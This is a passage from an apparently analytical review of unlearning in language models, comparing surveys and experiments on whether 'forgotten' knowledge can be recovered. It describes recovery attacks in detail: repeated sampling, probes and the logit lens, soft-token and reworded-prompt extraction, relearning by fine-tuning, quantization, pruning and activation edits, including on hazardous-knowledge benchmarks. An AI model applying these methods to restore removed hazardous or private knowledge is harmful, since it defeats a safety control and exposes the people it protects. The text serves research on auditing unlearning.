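| Model | 1 reply | 8 replies | 128 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.886 |
| Trained without the forget set | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.622 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 0.261 | 0.570 | 0.835 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.745 |
| BLUR-NPO, a variant of NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.552 |
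| RULE, the paper's own method | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.041 |

The reference model, which has never seen the invented authors, scores 0.622 with 128 replies. It has no knowledge of them to reveal, so this score reflects lucky guesses. NPO exceeds the reference by 0.037 with one reply and by 0.123 with 128, which suggests that it retains some knowledge that repeated sampling exposes. BLUR-NPO stays below the reference throughout, so its rise from 0.109 to 0.552 is not evidence that unlearning failed. The abstract's claim that almost all existing methods fail to achieve true forgetting is stronger than this table supports.

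In one of the paper's examples of this problem, a BBC article in MUSE reports that a Polish bus company is replacing route 666 to the town of Hel with route 669. The model retrained without the article also came up with 669 at least once in 64 attempts to give the new number.

Guessing matters even more in multiple-choice tests. Someone who picks at random among four options has a 90% chance of choosing the right one at least once in eight attempts. Reisizadeh and colleagues report that the accuracy version of their measure rises with $k$ for RMU on WMDP, but this rise alone can't show whether the model knows the answers or guesses them. They also had another model judge free-form answers and found a similar rise when sampling was highly random. This second result is more informative, although WMDP has no retrained reference model for comparison.

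RULE repeatedly samples the model during unlearning and adds any leaked answers to the forget set. It keeps leakage close to zero, far below that of a model that never learned the facts, which would sometimes guess right. This is ideal for someone who wants to block an answer, but it is a discrepancy under the output-matching definition of unlearning.

### Reading activations and weights

A probe looks for knowledge before it reaches the output. The tester feeds the model questions with proposed answers, some right and some wrong, and records the activation $h$ at one layer. A simple classifier then learns a direction $w$ and an offset $b$ such that

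$$p(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w^\top h + b)}}$$

is high for right answers and low for wrong ones. If it also works on questions outside its training set, the layer contains information that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, whatever the model finally prints.

Lynch and colleagues trained one such probe for every layer of both Harry Potter models. On easy questions, the two models' probes were about equally accurate, and both were significantly more accurate than the original model's own answers. They also tried an unsupervised probe, searching for a direction that gives opposite verdicts on opposite answers and using labels only to decide which end of the direction means "right". This probe was less consistent, and on hard questions it barely matched the accuracy of the models' own answers.

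Success on the easy questions could be a false positive for retained knowledge. Their wrong options are less plausible and less closely related to Harry Potter, so a probe could do well by detecting which option sounds like the books. The hard questions avoid much of this problem, and on them the probe for the unlearned model scored only slightly below the probe for the original. Running the same probes on a model that was not trained on the series would show how much accuracy comes from plausibility alone.

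In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) used the logit lens, which needs no trained classifier. This technique takes the matrix that turns the final layer's activations into word probabilities and applies it to earlier layers, giving a list of the most likely words at each one. In one of their examples, the "deleted" answer, Spain, becomes likely in the middle layers and disappears before the last.

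In one study, researchers deleted facts one at a time from GPT-J, an open model, using ROME, an editing method that changes a single layer. They counted an attack as successful if the right answer was among $B$ candidates. This measure suits an attacker who can check guesses, such as passwords, or a person who wants assurance that a model won't list their address among twenty. With $B = 20$, readings of the inner layers recovered 38% of 587 facts, and rephrased questions recovered 29%. With a single candidate, the best attack recovered 18%. The success rate reached 89% for one combination of editing method and dataset.

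The main experiments don't include a model that never knew the facts, so they don't show how much of these rates is due to chance. A model that understands only that a question asks for a country may well put Spain among its twenty most likely words. The 18% rate from a single candidate is harder to attribute to chance.

Patil and colleagues' best defence spread the probabilities evenly at every layer. On the same facts, this cut the success rate of the two internal attacks from about 37% each to about 2%, but rephrased questions still succeeded 28% of the time, as often as before. Training on rephrased questions helped only when the attacker used exactly the same wording.

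Activations change with each prompt, while weights stay fixed. In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) apply the output matrix to vectors in the weights they examine, which gives a list of the words each vector promotes. If the top words on a list all concern Harry Potter, for example, the vector probably helps to store that concept. They call such vectors "concept vectors" and check how much unlearning alters them.

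They found that existing methods hardly change the vectors and mostly suppress them while the model is running. When they destroyed the vectors directly, the associated knowledge disappeared and the models became less susceptible to adversarial prompts. The loss of the knowledge along with the vector is evidence that the vector had been storing it, whereas a list of related words shows only a correlation.

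Łucki and colleagues' pruning test removed what was blocking hazardous knowledge, whereas Hong and colleagues removed the knowledge itself. In Hong and colleagues' method, an intact concept vector is good evidence that knowledge was suppressed, but an altered one doesn't prove that it was removed, because the same knowledge may also be stored in vectors that nobody has identified.

### Context that supplies the missing knowledge

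Shumailov and colleagues use a thought experiment to argue against even exact unlearning. They imagine a model that builds concepts from a few basic ones, such as "big", "striped" and "gallops". A tiger is a big, striped cat, and a zebra is big and striped and gallops. Suppose the developer completely removes the tiger concept so that the model can't reason about tigers. "Big" and "striped" have to stay because the model needs them for zebras. A user can then describe a big, striped cat in the prompt, under any name, and the model can reason about it as before.

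They write $\hat{X}$ for the forbidden material, $M$ for the original model and $\hat{M}$ for the unlearned one. The concern is that for some prompt

$$M(\hat{X}) \approx \hat{M}(\text{prompt} + \hat{X}).$$

The right-hand side does not require $\hat{M}$ to have kept the removed concept. A model trained from scratch without the concept would respond to the same prompt in the same way, because it can learn from context and has the concept's building blocks. The argument therefore identifies a limit of using unlearning to control content, but gives no reason to think that the weights still contain the concept of a tiger.

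The remedy depends on where the knowledge came from. If it remained in the weights, a better unlearning method might remove it. If a user supplied it, the developer has to filter prompts and answers, or remove so much related knowledge that the model can no longer discuss zebras. Giving the same context to the unlearned model and the retrained reference would help identify the source. If both improve equally, the context explains the gain, but if the unlearned model improves more, it probably retained some of the knowledge.

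The limit is more serious when the user has to supply less. Someone who already knows a complete recipe gains little by pasting it into a prompt. The danger is greatest when the model needs only a short description and can work out the difficult steps from permitted knowledge, such as school chemistry. Shumailov and colleagues offer no experiments on how often this happens, and they acknowledge that models can't solve every task from a description. The problem should get worse as models get better at reasoning, because they will need fewer hints.

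Filters are also limited, because whether a request is harmful can depend on its context. To train a model to refuse listed topics, the developer has to foresee them, and a malicious user may learn from a refusal which recipe is worth pursuing. Shumailov and colleagues apply these arguments only to content control, not to privacy. A person who asks a company to forget their address has no grounds to complain about the model if another user types that address into a prompt.

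### Soft tokens and the false-positive problem

*Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, by Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025; not the group that developed FRP), challenges recovery claims most directly. A model converts each token of a prompt into a vector, a long list of numbers. Someone with full access to the model can add extra vectors, called soft tokens, and adjust them directly, without choosing words, until the model produces a chosen text. Earlier researchers had used soft tokens to extract supposedly unlearned information.

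Chen and colleagues counted how many soft tokens a model needed to produce the answers in TOFU. If unlearning had worked, an unlearned model should need more than a model that still retained the answers. As a control, they also tested the base model, which had not been trained on TOFU's invented authors. For Llama-2, the base model needed 3.07 tokens on average, the model fine-tuned on TOFU needed 2.95, and models unlearned with seven different methods needed between 3.06 and 3.40. Results for Llama-3 were similar. No two models differed significantly, so the attack was as effective on a model that had never learned the answers as on one fine-tuned on them.

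Finding no significant difference is weak evidence of equality, particularly because the counts varied widely from prompt to prompt. Chen and colleagues settled the question with a further experiment. They generated strings of random characters, which couldn't have appeared in the training data and in which no character helps to predict the next. One soft token made the models produce 150 such characters, and ten made them produce more than 400.

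The strings must have come from the soft tokens. In models of this size, one soft token consists of 4,096 adjustable numbers, which is ample room to store the roughly 1,000 bits of information in 150 characters drawn from 94 possibilities. Chen and colleagues compare the attack to prompt tuning, a form of fine-tuning that trains only an added prompt. In the extreme case, where a separate prompt is trained for each answer, prompt tuning teaches the model that answer.

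While preparing their tests, Chen and colleagues found that the Harry Potter model revealed all the unlearned information when they reworded the questions by hand and used its chat format. They suspect that its training had fitted it too closely to one layout of prompt and answer. A reworded question contains no optimised numbers that could hide an answer, so this simpler attack is better evidence that the model kept the knowledge than an optimised prompt is.

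As with relearning, an auditor can avoid the false positive by running the same attack on the retrained reference and counting only what the unlearned model yields beyond what the reference does. Where no reference exists, the auditor can at least try the attack on invented facts or random strings to see whether the attack itself can supply an answer. For instance, the 62.45% accuracy in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* would count as recovery only if a model that never learned the material scored near 25% under the same procedure.

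An optimised attack also needs separate questions for tuning and testing, as in Yuan and colleagues' stricter settings. Otherwise the attack itself can supply the answers it was tuned to produce. Attacks restricted to real tokens are less able to do this than attacks that use soft tokens. Chen and colleagues suggest that real-token attacks may suit audits better, but note that they often force only the opening words of an answer, which may not be enough to extract a particular passage.

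The protocol should also state the number of attempts, since the reference model's score in the *Leak@k* experiments rose from 0.169 to 0.622 through repetition alone. In their 2026 survey, Xu and colleagues ask testers to specify the reference, the sampling budget and the pass mark before judging the result.

Even a well-controlled audit may not establish whether a particular record was used in training. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work showing that training with and without a record can produce the same final model, in which case no test of the weights can determine whether the record was used. They suggest that auditors might then have to verify the unlearning procedure itself, whatever its effect on the model.

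## Surveys of 2023 and 2024

The first surveys of language model unlearning appeared before most of the recovery experiments. When the earliest survey came out in November 2023, only Patil and colleagues' attacks on edited models and Eldan and Russinovich's own warning were public. Lynch and colleagues' eight tests followed in February 2024, and Hu and colleagues' relearning results in June. The experiments on quantization, pruning and retraining with independent facts came out that autumn.

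### Success as a changed answer

Si, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs*, reviewed nine methods in November 2023, when nobody had tried any of the nine on a language model with more than seven billion weights. Their abstract promises "removal of harmful knowledge at a minimal cost" with no effect on unrelated knowledge. They define success by two goals. If $F(D;\theta)$ is the original model's output on data $D$, $\theta'$ the weights after unlearning and $d$ a distance between distributions, the goals are

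$$\max_{\theta'} d\left(F(D_f;\theta),\, F(D_f;\theta')\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \min_{\theta'} d\left(F(D_r;\theta),\, F(D_r;\theta')\right).$$

The retrained reference appears in neither. On the forget set $D_f$, the unlearned model only has to answer differently from the original, and a larger difference counts as better forgetting. Suppose the original gives the right answer to a four-option question a probability of 0.9. A model that never learned the fact gives it 0.25, and a model trained to avoid the right answer gives it 0. By this definition, the last model has forgotten best because it is furthest from the original. But it can avoid the right answers to hundreds of questions only if it can still identify them.

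Si and colleagues don't discuss any of the five recovery routes. The open problems they list are the damage done by repeated removal requests, the loss of ordinary language understanding around a topic, and whether unlearning in English carries over to German, French or Chinese. The last concerns a possible way to get around unlearning, which Lynch and colleagues later tested with Spanish and Russian prompts.

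The survey does warn that in-context methods, which add misleading examples to the prompt and leave the weights unchanged, leave harmful knowledge inside the model. The warning applies equally to EUL, which Si and colleagues place in another group. EUL inserts an extra layer into the network and trains only that layer on the forget set. Si and colleagues count the frozen weights as an advantage because the model's other knowledge stays undisturbed, but anyone with access to the weights can delete the layer and recover the original model. The survey doesn't mention this, and its early date doesn't explain the omission, since no experiment was needed to see the problem.

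Si and colleagues make a plainer mistake in their account of Who's Harry Potter, where they swap the labels on a prompt that needs knowledge of the books and one that needs only ordinary reading. Eldan and Russinovich's method is meant to remove the knowledge but leave the model able to read sentences about the books. In the survey's first example, Harry Potter walks up to someone and says "Hello. My name is", followed by a blank. This needs only ordinary reading, since the name is already in the sentence. The second example, "Harry Potter's two best friends are", also followed by a blank, needs knowledge of the books. Because Si and colleagues label them the other way round, on their reading a successfully unlearned model should still be able to name Ron and Hermione.

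Patil and colleagues' attacks were only two months old at the time, so a survey could easily miss them. Omitting Eldan and Russinovich's warning is harder to excuse, because the survey describes their paper at length.

### A survey that tried the model

In *The Frontier of Data Erasure* (March 2024), Qu, Ding and colleagues (not the Qiu and colleagues who wrote a later survey) tested an unlearned model themselves, which is unusual for a survey. They questioned the unlearned Harry Potter model and Llama 2, and began by praising the unlearned model's "impressive ability in forgetting text-based information". When asked about magical sports, for instance, it made up "Quaffling" and "Flutterball".

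Other questions were less successful. One produced only blank lines, and a request for a review of the second novel produced a summary of a detective story by "Mark P. Swift". Asked whether Ron and Hermione were students of Gryffindor, the model answered yes and described Gryffindor's Academy as a school "in the wizard world". Qu and colleagues conclude that well-designed prompts can still extract information from the books, and mention that the model also revealed the function of the Philosopher's Stone.

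The Gryffindor answer is weak evidence by itself. The question supplies both characters and the name of the house, and a model with no knowledge of the books would answer yes about half the time. The wizards are stronger evidence because the question doesn't mention them. Qu and colleagues also count inconsistency as a sign of poor unlearning. The model placed Sirius Black and Harry's parents in three different invented series, and in one answer attributed the Harry Potter books to Michael Morpurgo. But a model trained without the books would probably make things up too, so these answers are weak evidence of what the unlearned model had kept. Chen and colleagues later showed that the survey's conclusion was right by rewording their questions and getting all the supposedly unlearned information out of the same model.

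The finding had little effect on the rest of the survey. Its literature review still describes Eldan and Russinovich's method as one that "effectively erases" content related to Harry Potter, and the abstract presents current approaches as effective, with "insufficient data removal" as one of several hurdles. The survey gives examples of leakage but doesn't report how often it occurs. It also doesn't include fine-tuning or probing tests. Lynch and colleagues had used both on this model, but only a month earlier, so the omission is understandable.

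### A relearning measure without results

*Machine Unlearning for Traditional Models and Large Language Models* (Yi Xu, April 2024) is a short survey that covers classifiers as well as language models. It describes the Harry Potter method as having "effectively removed the original text from the model's memory". Two months earlier, Lynch and colleagues had reported that the resulting model did about as well as the original on trivia questions.

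Some older methods for classifiers give the unwanted examples random labels and train the model on them. Xu points out that this only disrupts the link between an example and its prediction, and that the information may still be encoded in the weights. Eldan and Russinovich's method similarly trains the model on substitute labels for the words in the books, but Xu's survey doesn't apply the criticism to it.

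Relearning does appear, in a list of evaluation measures taken over from work on classifiers. "Relearn time" is the number of passes through the data that an unlearned model needs to regain the original's accuracy. Xu also lists the Anamnesis Index,

$$\text{AIN} = \frac{T_{\text{unlearned}}}{T_{\text{scratch}}},$$

where $T$ is the amount of training a model needs to come within a set margin of the original's accuracy on the forgotten data. The numerator is for the unlearned model and the denominator for a model trained from scratch without that data. If the unlearned model recovers in 5 steps and the other needs 50, the index is 0.1, which suggests that the unlearned model had most of the knowledge already. An index near 1 means that it learns the material no faster than a model that has never seen it.

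Most of the 2024 relearning experiments lacked the control that the index's denominator provides. But Xu treats the index as useful only for "zero-shot" unlearning, in which the developer has no training samples, and reports no relearning result for any language model. The survey's other caveats are just as general, and none of them changes what it says about particular methods. Xu concedes in a comparison table that approximate unlearning can't guarantee removal and that private data may remain in the model, and calls in the closing section for forgetting that resists malicious attacks.

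### Three ticks for a frozen model

Zheyuan Liu, Dou and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning in Generative AI*, cover image generators and multimodal models as well as language models. Their survey dates from July 2024. On paper it sets the strictest standard of the group. Its main criterion, "accuracy", is the share of forget-set outputs $y_f$ that the unlearned model $g^*$ never produces:

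$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{|\tilde{D}_f|}\sum_{y_f \in \tilde{D}_f} I\left(g^*(x) \neq y_f \ \text{ for all } x \in X\right).$$

Here $I$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and $X$ is the set of all prompts. Read literally, the condition rules out every jailbreak and every case of in-context reintroduction. It also rules out any working model, including the retrained reference, because a user can paste $y_f$ into the prompt and ask the model to repeat it.

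The survey uses a tick to mark what a family of methods does well. "Locality" means that the model still answers as before on other topics, and "generalizability" means that forgetting extends to related material outside the forget set. In practice, researchers measure accuracy on a limited set of prompts, for instance by having GPT-4 judge whether replies are harmful, so the survey's ratings have to rest on such evidence.

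| Family of methods | Accuracy | Locality | Generalizability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent and relatives | ✓ | – | ✓ |
| Other gradient-based training | – | ✓ | – |
| Splitting the data into shards | ✓ | ✓ | – |
| Knowledge distillation | – | ✓ | – |
| Extra trainable layers | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Task vectors | ✓ | – | ✓ |
| Operations on small added modules | ✓ | – | ✓ |
| In-context unlearning | ✓ | ✓ | – |

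The only family of methods with all three ticks includes EUL, whose original weights still contain all the knowledge that was supposed to be removed. The family also includes a design that trains added layers on the user's data, then retrains them without the records to be deleted. This second design does remove the records if the rest of the model never saw them, but the ticks don't distinguish it from EUL.

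In-context unlearning also has a tick for accuracy in the table. Zheyuan Liu and colleagues explain elsewhere that it changes only the model's immediate outputs and leaves the underlying knowledge intact, but a reader who picks a method from the table won't see that explanation.

The survey discusses two recovery routes, jailbreaks and later fine-tuning, under future directions. It cites jailbreak attacks that succeeded nearly every time against GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, but those models had ordinary safety training and had not undergone unlearning. It also describes Eraser, a method that adds random text before and after its training queries to imitate jailbreaks. The discussion of fine-tuning covers the risk that a model acquires new undesirable knowledge when developers update it, but not the risk that the old knowledge returns.

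Hu and colleagues' relearning results were a month old at this point, and the quantization results did not yet exist. However, the date can't explain how Zheyuan Liu and colleagues treat Lynch and colleagues' paper, which they cite. They list it among earlier surveys and credit it with highlighting the importance of comprehensive evaluation, but leave out what the evaluation found. They also write that Eldan and Russinovich "achieved" the elimination of Harry Potter content.

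The same comparison of earlier surveys includes *Digital Forgetting in Large Language Models*, which Blanco-Justicia and colleagues published in April 2024. The comparison has columns for objectives, types of model, datasets and applications, but none for recovery, so it does not show how the survey treats recovery or whether a later version treats it differently.

### A call for adversarial tests

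A survey could already include this evidence in early 2024. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, by Sijia Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), appeared in February, the same month as Lynch and colleagues' paper. Liu, Yao and colleagues list among the field's main difficulties that attackers can reverse-engineer sensitive information from a model after attempts to delete it, citing Patil and colleagues, and conclude from this that unlearning needs "thorough and adversarial evaluations". Some of them knew the evidence at first hand. Hase and Bansal had written the earlier paper with Patil, and Casper was one of Lynch's co-authors.

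They base their evaluation requirements on the idea of an unlearning scope, the range of questions to which forgetting should apply. If a model is to forget a fact, it should also fail on paraphrases of the fact and on questions that need it as one step among several. They call these "hard" in-scope examples and liken the search for them to jailbreaking. Translated questions are another example, since work from 2023 suggested that unlearning with English examples might not hold in other languages. They also want evaluations to include hard examples just outside the scope, to check that the model hasn't lost neighbouring knowledge.

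They also call it "crucial" to test unlearned models after fine-tuning. In support, they cite four papers from 2023 on behaviour that unexpectedly re-emerged when people fine-tuned language models. One showed that fine-tuning can undo a chat model's safety training. They inferred that unlearned models could be affected in the same way, and Lynch and colleagues' relearning test supported this later the same month.

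To counter jailbreaks, Sijia Liu and colleagues propose "adversarial unlearning", based on the practice of training image classifiers on adversarial examples to make them harder to fool. To limit the extra computation, a developer could first locate the weights that matter for the knowledge to be removed and train only those. Yuan and colleagues later proposed a defence of this kind.

Sijia Liu and colleagues also doubt that methods that work through the prompt alone produce genuinely unlearned models. Unlike the other surveys, theirs also presents evidence against methods that change the weights. They cite Patil and colleagues for the point that sensitive information can persist in the weights after editing or unlearning, and argue that methods need to make "deep" changes to the model.

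The survey describes unlearning methods without rating them. Its overview table lists what each method tries to remove, how it works and how its developers tested it, with entries such as "No evaluation for unlearning efficacy" for one method. Readers can see which claims lack support, but not whether any particular method has failed, or by how much, because the survey gives no recovery figures, not even Patil and colleagues' 38%. The abstract describes unlearning as a future "pivotal element" in managing language models and doesn't mention recovery.

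Sijia Liu and colleagues call unlearning a "natural solution" to jailbreaks because it has worked as a defence against attacks in other fields. This fits poorly with the rest of their survey. A few pages earlier, they describe unlearned models as vulnerable to jailbreaks.

### From preprint to journal

Sijia Liu and colleagues substantially revised the preprint before *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the paper in 2025. The revision cites MUSE, so it dates from July 2024 or later. Comparing it with the February text shows how their position developed, though the journal's final wording may differ. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), a methods paper, cites the journal version.

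The revised closing section gives recovery a more prominent place in the research agenda. It includes a recommendation to "prioritize robustness" and lists "jailbreaking, relearning attacks, and in-context extraction" as weaknesses to address. It also recommends work on certified unlearning, meaning methods with a mathematical guarantee, but describes existing guarantees as mostly limited to smaller models and requiring training from scratch. It cites early evidence that a small core of the forget set may be decisive for preventing relearning. Quantization isn't on the list, possibly because Zhang and colleagues reported that problem too late, in October 2024.

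The evaluation section gained more reasons to distrust a good result. Membership inference tests, which are meant to detect whether a text was in the training data, work poorly on large language models. In a data forging attack, someone replaces the batches of text used in training with different ones that yield almost the same weights. A company could use this to claim that it had unlearned a record when it had done nothing. In 2025, Chen and colleagues raised a similar difficulty for audits.

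The revision changed little else. It added Lynch and colleagues' paper to the citations for adversarial evaluation, but the passage on fine-tuning still cited the same four papers from 2023, so the survey still left out the finding that relearning had worked on an unlearned model. The revision also kept the description of unlearning as a natural solution to jailbreaks.

A new table shows sample answers from models after unlearning, most of them produced with NPO. When asked for an invented TOFU author born in New York in 1936, the unlearned model outputs "John Smith", a fragment of a Polish word and the year. When given the opening of a news article or a passage from Harry Potter, it outputs rows of commas. Sijia Liu and colleagues comment that NPO encourages answers that diverge from the original model's, which is close to Si and colleagues' definition of success. The samples are responses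 to direct prompts, and none shows the same model's output after a few steps of fine-tuning.

### Claims that later evidence overtook

In their 2024 survey, Zheyuan Liu and colleagues warned that gradient ascent damages a model's other abilities, and later experiments supported this. They also gave the method ticks for accuracy and generalizability, but those ratings have not held up. Within months, Zhang and colleagues showed that storing a model in 4-bit form could undo much of the unlearning achieved by gradient ascent with a retain term. The survey correctly reports that NPO has a proven advantage over gradient ascent, but that advantage concerns how long the model stays useful, and Hu and colleagues' relearning worked about as well on both.

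The surveys by Si and colleagues, Yi Xu, and Zheyuan Liu and colleagues all contrast prompt-based methods, which leave knowledge in the model, with weight-based methods, which supposedly remove it. This contrast has held up less well. Their description of prompt-based methods is still accurate, but weight-based methods can also leave knowledge in the model. Deeb and Roger recovered most pretrained knowledge after unlearning with weight-based methods, and Hong and colleagues found that some such methods left concept vectors almost intact. For most weight-based methods in common use, the difference is in how accessible the knowledge remains, since recovering it takes a short training run instead of removing a prompt, which requires no skill.

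Unlearning has also not turned out to be a natural solution to jailbreaks. Later experiments have mostly treated jailbreaks as a threat to unlearned models, and the defences that help, such as the one by Yuan and colleagues, make the model lose some knowledge of neighbouring topics.

Sijia Liu and colleagues' demands have held up better than any of the verdicts, since researchers later ran nearly all the tests they called for. But the demands include no warning that a model can learn the answer from the recovery test itself. The main evidence for this, from Feng and colleagues and from Chen and colleagues, dates from 2025, so no survey of this period could have cited it. The Anamnesis Index in Yi Xu's list would have guarded against the problem in relearning tests.

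## Geng et al. (2025) and the rating of methods for robust forgetting

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) cite many of the recovery experiments from 2024 in *A Comprehensive Survey of Machine Unlearning Techniques for Large Language Models*. They posted the survey in February 2025 and revised it on 31 May. The same nine people wrote both versions, but the revision lists Qing Li first and has a new title, so other papers may cite it as Li, Geng and colleagues (2025), *A Survey of Machine Unlearning in Large Language Models*. The online listing keeps the old title and author order, and in August 2025 it showed no third version.

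Geng and colleagues cover evaluation more broadly than any survey from 2023 or 2024. They write that researchers must distinguish real forgetting from "mere suppression", because adversarial techniques can often recover suppressed knowledge. The survey's February version groups tests by whether the tester changes or examines the prompt, the output probabilities, or the model itself. It covers every main method of recovering knowledge except probing. The May version separates classical from adversarial evaluation and lists relearning, quantization, pruning, and changes to activations as ways to recover knowledge.

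The activation test works in a similar way to Łucki and colleagues' pruning. A tester runs the original and the unlearned model on the same text, records the activations at each layer, and takes the average difference between the two as a direction $\hat r$ of length 1. While the unlearned model answers questions, the tester removes that direction from each activation $h$:

$$h' = h - (\hat r^\top h)\,\hat r.$$

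If the answers come back, unlearning added something that was blocking them. Geng and colleagues report that this works but give no figures. The only recovery figures in their February evaluation section are Zhang and colleagues' averages of 21% and 83% for quantization.

In the same section, Geng et al. are less careful about what a test can prove. They report that a little general context about Harry Potter brings back suppressed knowledge, but don't mention that one of Lynch and colleagues' summaries supplied the names of the main characters. They also misdescribe the statistical test behind TOFU's "forget quality". The test compares the unlearned model with the retrained reference, but they describe it as comparing the model before and after unlearning, with a smaller difference meaning more successful unlearning. If that were right, a method that changed nothing would get a perfect score.

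### Ratings without a stated test

In May, Geng and colleagues added a table that rates ten families of methods as low, medium or high on utility, "robust forgetting" and efficiency. The February version had summarised the same families by their known weaknesses. The comparison below leaves out efficiency.

| Family | Utility (May) | Robust forgetting (May) | Weakness named in February |
|---|---|---|---|
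| Gradient ascent | Low | High | Harms utility |
| Locate-then-unlearn | High | High | Complex, and depends on precise localisation |
| Preference optimisation, such as NPO | High | Medium | Harms utility |
| Reinforcement learning | High | Medium | Harms utility, and complex |
| Representation engineering, such as RMU | High | Medium | More susceptible to adversarial attacks |
| Relabelling, as in Who's Harry Potter | Low | Medium | Knowledge returns after relearning |
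| Knowledge distillation | Medium | Medium | Knowledge returns after relearning |
| Task vectors | Low | Medium | Imprecise localisation |
| Contrastive decoding | Medium | Medium | Doesn't truly remove knowledge |
| Changes to inputs or outputs | High | Low | Doesn't truly remove knowledge |

Geng and colleagues don't define "robust" and cite no experiment, score or threshold for any of the ratings. A reader can't tell whether "High" means that the forgetting lasted after fine-tuning, that it lasted after compression, or just that the method scored well on an ordinary forgetting benchmark.

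Some of the ratings are hard to reconcile with the February text. Contrastive decoding trains a second model on the forget set and uses its predictions to correct the original model's output during generation. In February, Geng and colleagues criticised both this family and input/output methods, in the same sentence, for not truly removing knowledge, but in May they rated one Medium and the other Low. They also wrote in February that preference optimisation often struggles to preserve utility, then rated it High for preserving utility in May. The February summary didn't mention recovery for either of the two families rated High for forgetting, which may explain their rating. But it didn't mention recovery for preference optimisation either, and that family was rated only Medium.

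The survey rates gradient ascent above RMU for robustness, which also conflicts with a paper it cites. Hu and colleagues got models to complete sentences on hazardous topics again after unlearning with gradient ascent, but not after unlearning with RMU. This was one of several measures, and RMU failed on others, but the result gives no reason to rank gradient ascent higher.

The May table is easier to use than the February summary but contains less information about recovery. The summary accompanying the May table omits the earlier version's warnings that relearning had defeated relabelling and that RMU was open to attack.

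### Testing the rating for gradient ascent

In explaining the table, Geng and colleagues write that gradient ascent "excels in robustly forgetting target data" but seriously harms utility. Their formal statement of the task suggests one way to arrive at this view. They define unlearning as

$$\min_\theta\{-\mathcal{L}_f(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_r(\theta)\},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_f$ is the model's prediction error on the forget set, $\mathcal{L}_r$ is its error on the retain set, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second. With $\lambda = 0$ this is plain gradient ascent. As in Si and colleagues' definition, the retrained reference doesn't appear and every further increase in the forget-set error counts as better forgetting, so a method that does nothing except increase it will look excellent.

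Compression results give the rating some support, because the effects of plain gradient ascent survived 4-bit storage. Zhang and colleagues call this apparently absolute forgetting "misleading", because the model had lost everything else too. In their results, the plain NPO model also scored zero on both the forgotten and the retained news articles at full precision, but in 4 bits it scored 25.4 on questions about the forgotten articles and 27.9 on questions about the retained ones. The zeros at full precision therefore didn't show which of the two models had actually lost the knowledge.

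Resistance to compression doesn't require so much damage either. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) also reports a severe loss of utility after quantization for plain gradient ascent and plain NPO. Its own method makes forgetting hold across a wider region around the final weights, so that rounding errors don't move the model out of that region, and it perturbs only about 0.1% of the weights. The paper appeared too late for the survey to include, but it weakens any case for preferring gradient ascent before compression.

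Relearning is a harder test, and evidence from it was available in time for the survey. Besides their experiments on invented authors and hazardous knowledge, Hu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b-chat to memorise an excerpt from *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix*, then used gradient ascent to unlearn it. They fine-tuned the unlearned model on general facts about Harry, Ron and Hermione, written by GPT-4 and containing no text from the excerpt. Given the first half of 15 passages, the model then produced continuations much closer to the book, and the effect was especially clear after gradient ascent and NPO. Part of that gain could come from a damaged model writing ordinary English again, since any fluent continuation shares some words with the original. But the model also reproduced some passages word for word, which it couldn't have learned from the general facts.

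A later experiment distinguishes more clearly between damaging a model and removing knowledge from it. In the 100-request test in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu and colleagues used gradient ascent to make Yi-6B forget scientific abstracts and computer code, then fine-tuned it on the forget set. They also tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test with five options, where guessing would score about 20%.

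| Model | Forget set | Retain set | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.9 | 65.5 | 39.6 | 73.1 |
| Unlearned, learning rate $5\times10^{-6}$ | 9.1 | 6.2 | 0.0 | 19.6 |
| The same model after relearning | 80.0 | 64.9 | 39.9 | 70.2 |
| Unlearned, learning rate $3\times10^{-5}$ | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 19.3 |
| The same model after relearning | 2.1 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 19.7 |

The relearning text was the forget set itself, so the return of forget accuracy to 80.0% could be new learning. The mathematics results are better evidence that the unlearned model kept hidden abilities. At the lower learning rate, the share of problems it solved fell from about 40% to zero, then returned to 40% after brief training on abstracts and code. That training is very unlikely to have taught it school mathematics from nothing, so gradient ascent had suppressed the ability without removing it. Because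 a complete collapse can be temporary, a forget score near zero is weak evidence about what remains in the weights.

After unlearning at the higher rate, relearning restored nothing. Other models showed the same pattern. Gradient ascent cut Llama-3-8B's forget accuracy from 76.4% to 0.4% at a moderate rate and to 0.0% at a high one. Relearning restored it to 76.5% in the first case but left it at 0.02% in the second. Before relearning, Xu and colleagues could tell the two cases apart only by examining the model's internals. On Yi-6B, their measure of how far the average activations had moved was about 12 after unlearning at the lower rate in the table and 133 at the higher one. A measure like this could provide some basis for rating robust forgetting. The preprint appeared in the same month as the revised survey, so Geng and colleagues can't be faulted for leaving it out.

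*ShadowBench* (2026) finds a similar link between forgetting and damage by asking about a target without naming it. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, gradient ascent lowered accuracy on these indirect questions from 100 to 38.9, but accuracy on a control set that should have stayed high also fell, to 48.4. On Qwen3-8B, accuracy stayed higher on both the control set (76.8) and the indirect questions (58.4), and a second measure of indirect knowledge fell only to 93.5. The paper concludes that on Llama, gradient ascent forgets only by badly damaging the weights.

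The rating can therefore be defended in a narrow sense. With the attacks tried so far, nobody has recovered the forgotten material from a model after plain gradient ascent was run hard enough. Replacing all the weights with random numbers would also prevent recovery and would earn the same ratings, High for forgetting and Low for utility.

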